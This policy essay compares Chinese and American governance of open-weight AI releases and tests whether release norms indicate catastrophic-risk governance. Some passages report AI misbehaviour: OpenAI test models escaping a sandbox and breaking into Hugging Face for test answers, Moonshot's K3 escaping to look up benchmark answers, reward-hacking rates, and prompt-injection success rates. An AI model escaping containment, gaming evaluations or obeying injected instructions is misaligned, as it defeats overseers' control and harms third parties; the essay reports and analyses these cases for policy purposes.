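| AI that generates malicious code and alters it to escape detection, above set thresholds, and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
| Models trained on the state's "core data" and then offered as services | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks | Licence |
| Weights, source code and architecture of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or in the global top ten on certain measures | Licence |

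A model has to meet only one of the three tests in the last row. No Chinese model released by October 20 had used 10^26 operations in training, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of that. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest because it counts usage and training efficiency as well as ability, and the ministries don't name a body to do the ranking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", but Akin and ChinaTalk treat training data as a separate item.

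#### What is in force

The bans and licences are still proposals, and the consultation on them ended on November 15. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, also describes them as proposals, although the firm seems to have written it before the consultation closed.

The registration duty took effect on October 16 and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. Under the Commerce Ministry's announcement, the company must provide the names of the parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not require safety tests. Exporters judge for themselves whether their technology is on the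 list.

At first it was unclear whether publishing weights counted as licensing them for use abroad. An open licence gives foreigners permission to use the model, but the developer signs no contract with any of them. ChinaTalk noticed that the form has a field for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. State media then indicated that publishing does count. On October 22 Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open release and overseas licensing, as IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported the next day.

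The whole process had taken those two companies at most six days. DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters at the time, so it may have registered because of the ranking test. Its models accounted for 27 percent of OpenRouter usage in August, more than any other developer's.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was a clearer case. Moonshot announced it a week after the registration duty began and published the weights about as quickly as it had for K3 in July. The company presumably registered, although the state account had named only DeepSeek and MiniMax. If so, registration did not stop or noticeably delay the release of a model above the proposed size limit.

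#### How the draft treats open releases

The ministries want open-sourcing to qualify for an automatic licence, along with Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and joint research that uses foreign resources. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes the automatic licence as "immediate approval upon filing". Technology that is already public would need no licence.

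Under these rules, a developer would need an ordinary licence to sell one foreign bank a private copy of a restricted model to run on the bank's own machines, but would get an automatic licence to release the same model to the whole world. If the main worry were that a dangerous model might reach criminals, the rules would be stricter for the public release than for the private sale. They make more sense as protection for trade secrets, combined with support for open source. In July officials had considered limiting foreign downloads of weights, but by October they had chosen to make approval easy for open releases.

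The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, however, and the proposed ban on malicious-code tools might cover an open model. Whether it does depends largely on how officials classify a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. If they treat it as a tool for finding flaws, it would be a restricted technology, and its developer could publish it with an automatic licence. If they treat it as a tool for generating malicious code and it meets the thresholds, it would be banned. GLM-5.3 both finds flaws and writes working exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think that a system's purpose may matter as well as its ability, which would favour a developer that calls its model a coding assistant.

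The draft has no comparable control on AI models for biology. The ministries propose to ban the export of laboratory techniques that make pathogens more dangerous, such as gain-of-function modification, but none of the AI items that Akin lists depends on a model's ability to help with such work. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus would need a licence if it were very large or highly ranked, and that licence would be automatic for an open release.

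China may yet require AI developers to test their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in early November the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. They do not report whether the standards will apply to published weights.

### What Washington controls

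The United States came closest to a federal rule on weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Its compute threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure China's ministries proposed 21 months later. Published weights were exempt. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang report that nothing has replaced it.

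The exemption for published weights follows from the logic of export control, which cannot keep foreigners from getting something that anyone can download. But a company would have needed permission to send private weights to a single overseas data centre, but not to post them online, even though the private transfer is easier to control.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open models and leaves the decision to release them to developers. It also directs CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Chinese regulators test the same models to make sure they respect the party's limits, so both governments have made political content a more explicit part of their testing than weapons.

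CAISI's work on hacking goes well beyond that but gives the agency no power over a release. When CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, they could only tell people what was coming. American developers of open models have even less contact with government testers, because the administration left such models out of its voluntary review scheme in August.

The federal government has been much tougher with closed models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Reuters reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but Mythos remained available only to selected American organisations. For the same reason, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first as a preview for selected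 partners, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

These episodes show that Washington can act within weeks when officials are worried about a model. Its actions worked because the models were closed. Anthropic could switch Fable off and later switch it back on, which nobody could have done with GLM-5.3. Cheung and Wang argue that the government has no legal tool for controlling weights, which seems right for weights that are already public. If an American company announced that it was about to publish the weights of a model like Mythos, an order like the one in June might stop it, but no such case has arisen.

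#### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law covering open releases. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and the largest must also publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and summarise the results of their assessments. Publishing weights counts as a release because it gives other people a model to copy or modify.

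California's law requires companies to disclose what they did and follow their own frameworks, and does not let the state block a model's release. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

SB 53 also doesn't cover the strongest open models. By the estimates ChinaTalk uses, no Chinese model was above the law's compute threshold in October, even though GLM-5.3 was by then the best open-weight model at hacking. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they get more ability out of less computation, and a rule based on computation will tend not to cover their models. The parameter and ranking tests in China's draft would cover more of them.

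### Proposals to ban or label Chinese models

By July 2026 American officials and commentators were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries, and labels showing a model's origin. The Trump administration had raised the idea of banning Chinese models, according to an August article in KrASIA. American technology companies objected, led by Nvidia, which signed an open letter against restrictions. Jason Corso, of the University of Michigan, said the simplest way to ban the models would be to make using them illegal, since nobody can remove them from the internet.

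Analysts expected no action before Xi's visit to Washington in September. On September 8, three American security agencies warned companies about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese developers and recommended defences. China's Commerce Ministry objected the next day, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). In October the ministry protested against American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). None of these reports describes a ban or labelling rule that had taken effect.

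Even if Congress banned the use of Chinese models, the ban would do little about catastrophic risk. American hospitals and security companies would obey it, but a ransomware group abroad would keep its copy. Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, would have had to use something else. A ban might protect American customers from hidden backdoors, a concern that officials and some companies raise, although Corso knew of no documented case. It would also help American developers who lose business to cheaper Chinese models.

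Labels would cost less and could be useful to buyers. An attacker has no reason to care about them.

### The two systems on one scale

The table compares what each government could do about a developer that was about to publish weights, as of early December 2026.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test for catastrophic misuse | None. Content tests apply to services for the Chinese public | No federal duty. SB 53 in California makes the largest developers publish and follow a risk framework |
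| Power to delay | Registration before export, with no fixed waiting period. Licensing is proposed, but automatic for open releases | No standing power over open models. The government can ask for a preview, as with GPT-5.6 |
| Power to forbid | Proposed for some hacking tools and for models trained on core data. Officials could also act informally | None for published weights. Untested for weights that a company has yet to publish |
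| Use against an open release | None known | None known |
| Use against other AI access or deals | Meta's purchase of Manus, undone in 2026 | Foreign access to Fable and Mythos, blocked in June 2026 |

China has more formal authority over open releases than the United States, and would have considerably more if the ministries adopted the draft as written. The gap in informal authority is larger. Few Chinese companies would publish a model after an official told them not to, whereas an American company could go to court.

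The last row shows what has moved the two governments to act. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Standard, 2026) reports that in April China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up. The aim was to keep technology and talent from a rival. The American order on Fable and Mythos was partly about rivalry too, since it restricted access by nationality, and a French hospital lost access just as a French criminal did. But the administration was worried about what people could do with the models, and it relented on Fable when the safeguards improved. The American order is the clearest case in either country of a government linking access to a model with its safety.

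China's Commerce Ministry gives safety reasons for its draft. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's briefing, it fears that malicious-code tools could reach "non-state actors" and wants AI to stay under human control. That explanation is plausible for the hacking items. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly about intellectual property, and the draft's treatment of private sales and open releases supports that reading. Chinese officials may not see the two motives as separate, though, since Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security.

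American policy towards Chinese models is also mostly about competition. The complaints about distillation, smuggled Nvidia chips and dependence on a rival's software are legitimate, but a Chinese model trained without distillation or smuggled chips would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Whether the rules have changed releases

Ding and Anderson see a change in Chinese practice since October. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models that are weaker at offensive hacking, and Alibaba introduced the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without publishing its weights. If Beijing's draft caused this change, the state has begun to shape release norms before any ban or licence exists.

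The timing only partly supports that. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro one week after the draft, which is too little time to remove material from two stages of training and run them again, so it must have decided earlier. It could have been reacting to the ministry's private meetings, its own test results, or the criticism of K3. Tencent had a little more time before it released Hy4 in early November, but not much for a change to training.

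Developers also had other reasons to be careful. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, although Ding and Anderson do not report whether the hackers ran downloaded weights or how much the model helped. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon reach the point "where it's actually possible to do harm", so Tencent may not need a ministry's instruction to be careful.

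Alibaba's decision to withhold weights is the one most likely to reflect government influence. Alibaba attended the ministry's meetings, its flagships are above the size threshold, and in September it announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. But it also closed its top Qwen model in April, before any draft had appeared, and Webster attributed that to its cloud business, which earns more when customers have to use the model through Alibaba. Open releases would qualify for an automatic licence under the draft, so the text itself gave Alibaba little reason to hold back. It may have feared stricter final rules or wanted the revenue. It could still publish the weights later, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max.

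Companies may also react in the opposite way. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to rush out their largest models before the rules become final. This would lead to less testing before publication, at least for a few months, even though the government wanted more.

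## Whether release norms predict how well a country governs catastrophic risk

Release norms are a poor guide to how well a country governs catastrophic risk. Companies have started and stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models while the rules stayed the same, and governments have tightened their control without changing what companies publish. Companies under the same government also make opposite choices. Outsiders can't learn from published weights how a developer guards its unreleased models or controls them during its own tests. A release would still be strong evidence of bad governance if the model gave attackers a dangerous new ability and its developer had not seriously tested it.

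Governing catastrophic risk well means identifying which models and practices could cause mass harm, then preventing or limiting that harm. Companies and governments each do part of this work. Most of it happens out of public view, so people look for visible signs that tend to accompany it.

### Five tests of an indicator

A visible sign is a good indicator of a country's governance if it passes these tests:

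1. It changes when governance gets better or worse, and otherwise stays the same.
2. It gives similar readings for companies under the same rules. If the readings differ widely, they describe the companies more than the country.
3. It agrees with evidence that people have collected in other ways.
4. It covers the main ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
5. Nobody can improve the reading without also reducing the risk.

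The tests apply to both versions of the claim. Critics of open release see a high share of open-weight flagship models as a bad sign, while Zuckerberg's argument implies that it is a good one.

### Rules and releases have changed separately

Meta published the weights of its flagship model in April 2025 and kept its next flagship closed in April 2026. No US rule on weights changed in between. Anyone who took closed flagships as a sign of good governance would have had to rate US governance higher because of one company's decision.

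Two months later the reverse happened. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. OpenAI launched it to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). The government had become much more involved in releases, but none of the five best-known American companies had an open-weight flagship model before these interventions or soon after them. Similarly, in October China began requiring some exporters of AI technology to register, and Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it had promised.

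Companies can also weaken their own safety rules without their release practices showing it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept their flagship models closed throughout, while Meta switched from an open flagship to a closed one, which critics of open release would have counted as an improvement.

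Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model after Beijing proposed export controls, which is the best evidence of a connection between rules and releases. But it had done the same in April, before the proposal.

Companies under the same rules also release models differently. ByteDance and DeepSeek have the same regulators, but ByteDance keeps its flagship model closed and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its own. Chinese rules allow both. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most American ones don't, so nationality is a useful guide to release practice, but it doesn't replace looking at the individual company.

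### Two measures of the same companies

A single number for each country hides these differences, and the choice of number affects the ranking. One measure could be the share of leading companies that publish their flagship model's weights. Another could be the share of open models whose developers reported testing whether the model could help cause mass harm. The strictest version of the second measure counts only tampering evaluations, which Casper and colleagues looked for in their survey of 2025 models.

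The table shows both measures for ten companies. It lists the status of each flagship in early June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and the institute's score out of a possible 4.3.

| Company | Newest flagship, early June 2026 | Tampering evaluation for its surveyed 2025 model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | No open model | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Closed | Yes | 2.28 |
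| Google | Closed | None reported | 2.01 |
| Meta | Closed | Not surveyed | 1.32 |
| xAI | Closed | Not surveyed | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | Open | None reported | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Closed | None reported | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Open | None reported | 0.47 |
| Moonshot AI | Open | Not surveyed | Not rated |
| ByteDance | Closed | Not surveyed | Not rated |

None of the five American companies had an open flagship model, while three of the five Chinese companies did. In the full survey, OpenAI was the only one of five American developers to report a tampering evaluation, and none of the four Chinese developers reported one. If closed flagships count as safer, the United States does better on both measures, but its lead on the second depends on one company.

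The measures do worse at ranking companies. Google and Alibaba get identical readings, because in June each had a closed flagship and neither had reported a tampering evaluation for its surveyed open model, yet their index scores are more than a point apart. OpenAI and Google get the same reading on the first measure and opposite readings on the second. Anthropic has no reading on the second because it has never released an open-weight model to test, which counts neither for nor against it.

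The ranking also depends on which hazard is considered, as four of the better-documented open releases show. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for both biological and hacking ability, including after training it to misbehave. Meta tested Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risk but gave it a hacking rating carried over from another model. Z.ai published hacking scores for GLM-5.3, and Moonshot did so for K3.1 Pro, but neither company's published results for those models include a weapons-related biology test. Both Chinese releases and one of the two American ones therefore have documented hacking tests, while only the American releases have documented biology tests. Four hand-picked releases can't establish which country does better, but they show that "documented hazard tests" is not yet a single measure.

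A developer could game either measure. It can lower its share of open flagships by giving its best model a new name and calling the published one something else. The hazard-testing measure is even easier to game. A developer that publishes ten models, two of them dangerous, would score 80 percent by testing only the eight harmless ones but 20 percent by testing only the two dangerous ones. A better measure would ignore the harmless models.

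### Outside ratings and signed commitments

The American companies score better on the index, averaging 1.78 against 0.74 for the three Chinese companies the institute rated. At the country level, this is consistent with the view that releasing flagship models openly is associated with weaker governance.

Within countries, the agreement mostly disappears. The six rated companies in the table with closed flagships scored from 0.65, a fail, to 2.66, the best in the industry. The two with open flagships, Z.ai and DeepSeek, scored 0.88 and 0.47, about the same as Alibaba and xAI, whose flagships were closed. Eight companies are too few for firm conclusions, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for most of the difference in scores between open and closed companies, and they differ from the others in many ways besides release practice.

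The scores also depend partly on release practice. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by further training. This is nearly impossible once the weights are public, so open developers lose some marks for publishing them. Most of the other indicators cover things a company can do whether or not it publishes weights, such as protecting whistleblowers or letting outsiders test a model before release.

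The experts graded companies, not governments. Mistral, a French company, came last, although the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, and they called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity". The American and Chinese averages are therefore harder to compare than they look, because the American grades mostly measure what companies chose to do, while the Chinese grades also include what the state required.

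The two countries differ more in whether their developers publish safety frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation nonprofit METR, included twelve companies in late 2025, nine of them American and none Chinese. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had still found no framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. MLex (2025) indicates that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined shortly before the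 French summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found later in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

American signatories did better. Seven of the nine original ones are on METR's list, all but IBM and Inflection AI. However, IBM wrote more about filtering hazardous training data than any other developer in the survey by Casper and colleagues, so a company can be careful with a model without having a framework.

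The reverse is also possible, because a company can publish a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the published documents and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would reach only 51 percent. The median score was less than 20 percent.

The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer whose best model is four months behind could argue that the commitments don't cover that model, even if it is the most dangerous one anyone can download.

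China's own industry commitments have more Chinese signatories but require less. The first seventeen companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot. The signatories promised to have specialists attack their models before release and to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They did not promise to withhold a model that proved too dangerous. Their testing priorities were reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare and finance, with no mention of weapons or hacking. DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business made the same promises but chose opposite release practices, so signing predicts openness no better than nationality does.

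Tests of how models behave give mixed results. Whitehead reported that open models were generally easier to hijack in a December 2026 comparison of AI agents by the start-up Gray Swan. The worst result came from an open model made by the American company Nvidia. Attackers who hid instructions in what the agent read succeeded against it 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also closed, exploited loopholes to score well without doing the work in 62.8 percent of the scenarios testing for it, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 percent. So two closed American models differed widely on a behaviour that matters for loss of control.

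### What nobody can learn from published weights

Release practice bears directly on one danger, that somebody will misuse a downloaded model. It says nothing about several others.

One risk is theft of unreleased weights. The Seoul signatories committed to put "robust security controls" around these weights, but outsiders can't tell whether they have. The Future of Life Institute said it could not assess how companies protect their weights because they rarely disclose it. Open developers face this risk too, because they also keep some weights private. Moonshot trained a version of K3.1 Pro without removing the hacking material and did not publish it. OpenAI made copies of gpt-oss that were as capable as it could make them at biology and hacking. Anyone who stole one of these would have a more dangerous model than the one on Hugging Face.

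Release practice also doesn't show what a company does with a model before customers see it. The institute's reviewers found that companies had barely examined this. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Developers are likely to use their strongest models internally first, often with fewer restrictions, so much of the risk may come before release.

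#### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during that period. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an AI system that got into part of the company's internal network, took some credentials and accessed a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the system had tampered with the public models on the site.

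When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which model was behind the attack. It considered both a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated and an open-weight model with no restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that the attacker was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype it never intended to release. To measure their hacking ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left its usual filters off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

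Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI-assisted monitoring system, then investigated it with a separate open Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse and first tried leading models from commercial providers. Those providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and did in hours what would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data left the company.

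Anyone judging by release practice would have expected the opposite roles, because OpenAI's flagship was closed and Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. One incident doesn't show that closed companies control their models worse. Open developers have similar problems, as when Moonshot's K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

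Because the weights were private, OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype after the attack and stop its researchers from using it. It could not have done this with a published model. But the closed release policy had done nothing to prevent the attack. The Future of Life Institute's ranking did not predict it either, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence six weeks before the attack and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. The institute had, however, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use began, which was more warning than a list of published models could have given.

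### What a reckless release would show

Defenders of release practice as an indicator have a good reply. Open-weight releases are public and permanent, and anyone can test the models. If a company released a model that could help kill thousands of people, nobody would need a survey or a leaked memo to know that its government had failed to stop the release.

A reckless open-weight release can be strong evidence that a country governs catastrophic risk badly, even though the absence of one is much weaker evidence that it governs well. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in a given year such a release would happen in 5 percent of well-governed countries with a capable AI industry and in 50 percent of badly governed ones. Someone who starts out thinking a country is equally likely to be either should put the chance that it is badly governed at about 91 percent after a reckless release, and at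 about 34 percent after a year without one. The absence of a release is no evidence about governance in a country where no developer can make a model dangerous enough for its release to be reckless.

The reply depends on the release being reckless, and most open releases are not. A release is reckless only if someone who removed the model's safeguards could do serious harm with it, the model gives attackers something they could not already get, and the developer skipped the tests that would have revealed this or ignored the results.

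The release of GLM-5.3 comes closest to linking a country's release practice to weak governance of catastrophic risk. GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to build complete exploits on ExploitBench, and Z.ai published it without reporting a tampering evaluation. However, Z.ai did delay releasing the weights, and nobody has traced a serious attack to the model. The release is evidence that Z.ai was incautious, but it is weaker evidence about China, because no American rule would have required a tampering evaluation either.

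The reply therefore supports a narrower indicator than the share of open flagships. It would cover only open releases that set a new high for open-weight models in a dangerous skill, such as hacking or work with pathogens, and record whether the developer published a tampering evaluation before releasing the weights. Because harmless models are excluded, a company can't raise its score by testing them. The indicator is also harder to fake, since outsiders can repeat the evaluation on the same weights and compare results. If a government began to require such tests, the indicator would change with the next qualifying release.

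The three mid-2026 releases that qualify in hacking, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, are all Chinese. None of their developers published a tampering evaluation with the release, though outsiders published an assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out. American developers get no score on this indicator, rather than a good one, because none of their open models has led the field at hacking since 2025. OpenAI did publish a tampering evaluation for gpt-oss, the closest American case, but that model was roughly level with the Chinese open models of its day.

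Even this narrower indicator mainly describes developers. Judging a country also requires knowing whether anyone outside the company could have stopped the release after a bad result, and whether they saw the result in time. No rule in either country ensures this, although the Chinese government could probably have stopped all three releases. The indicator also does not apply to companies that never publish weights, so an event like the attack on Hugging Face would not affect the indicator.
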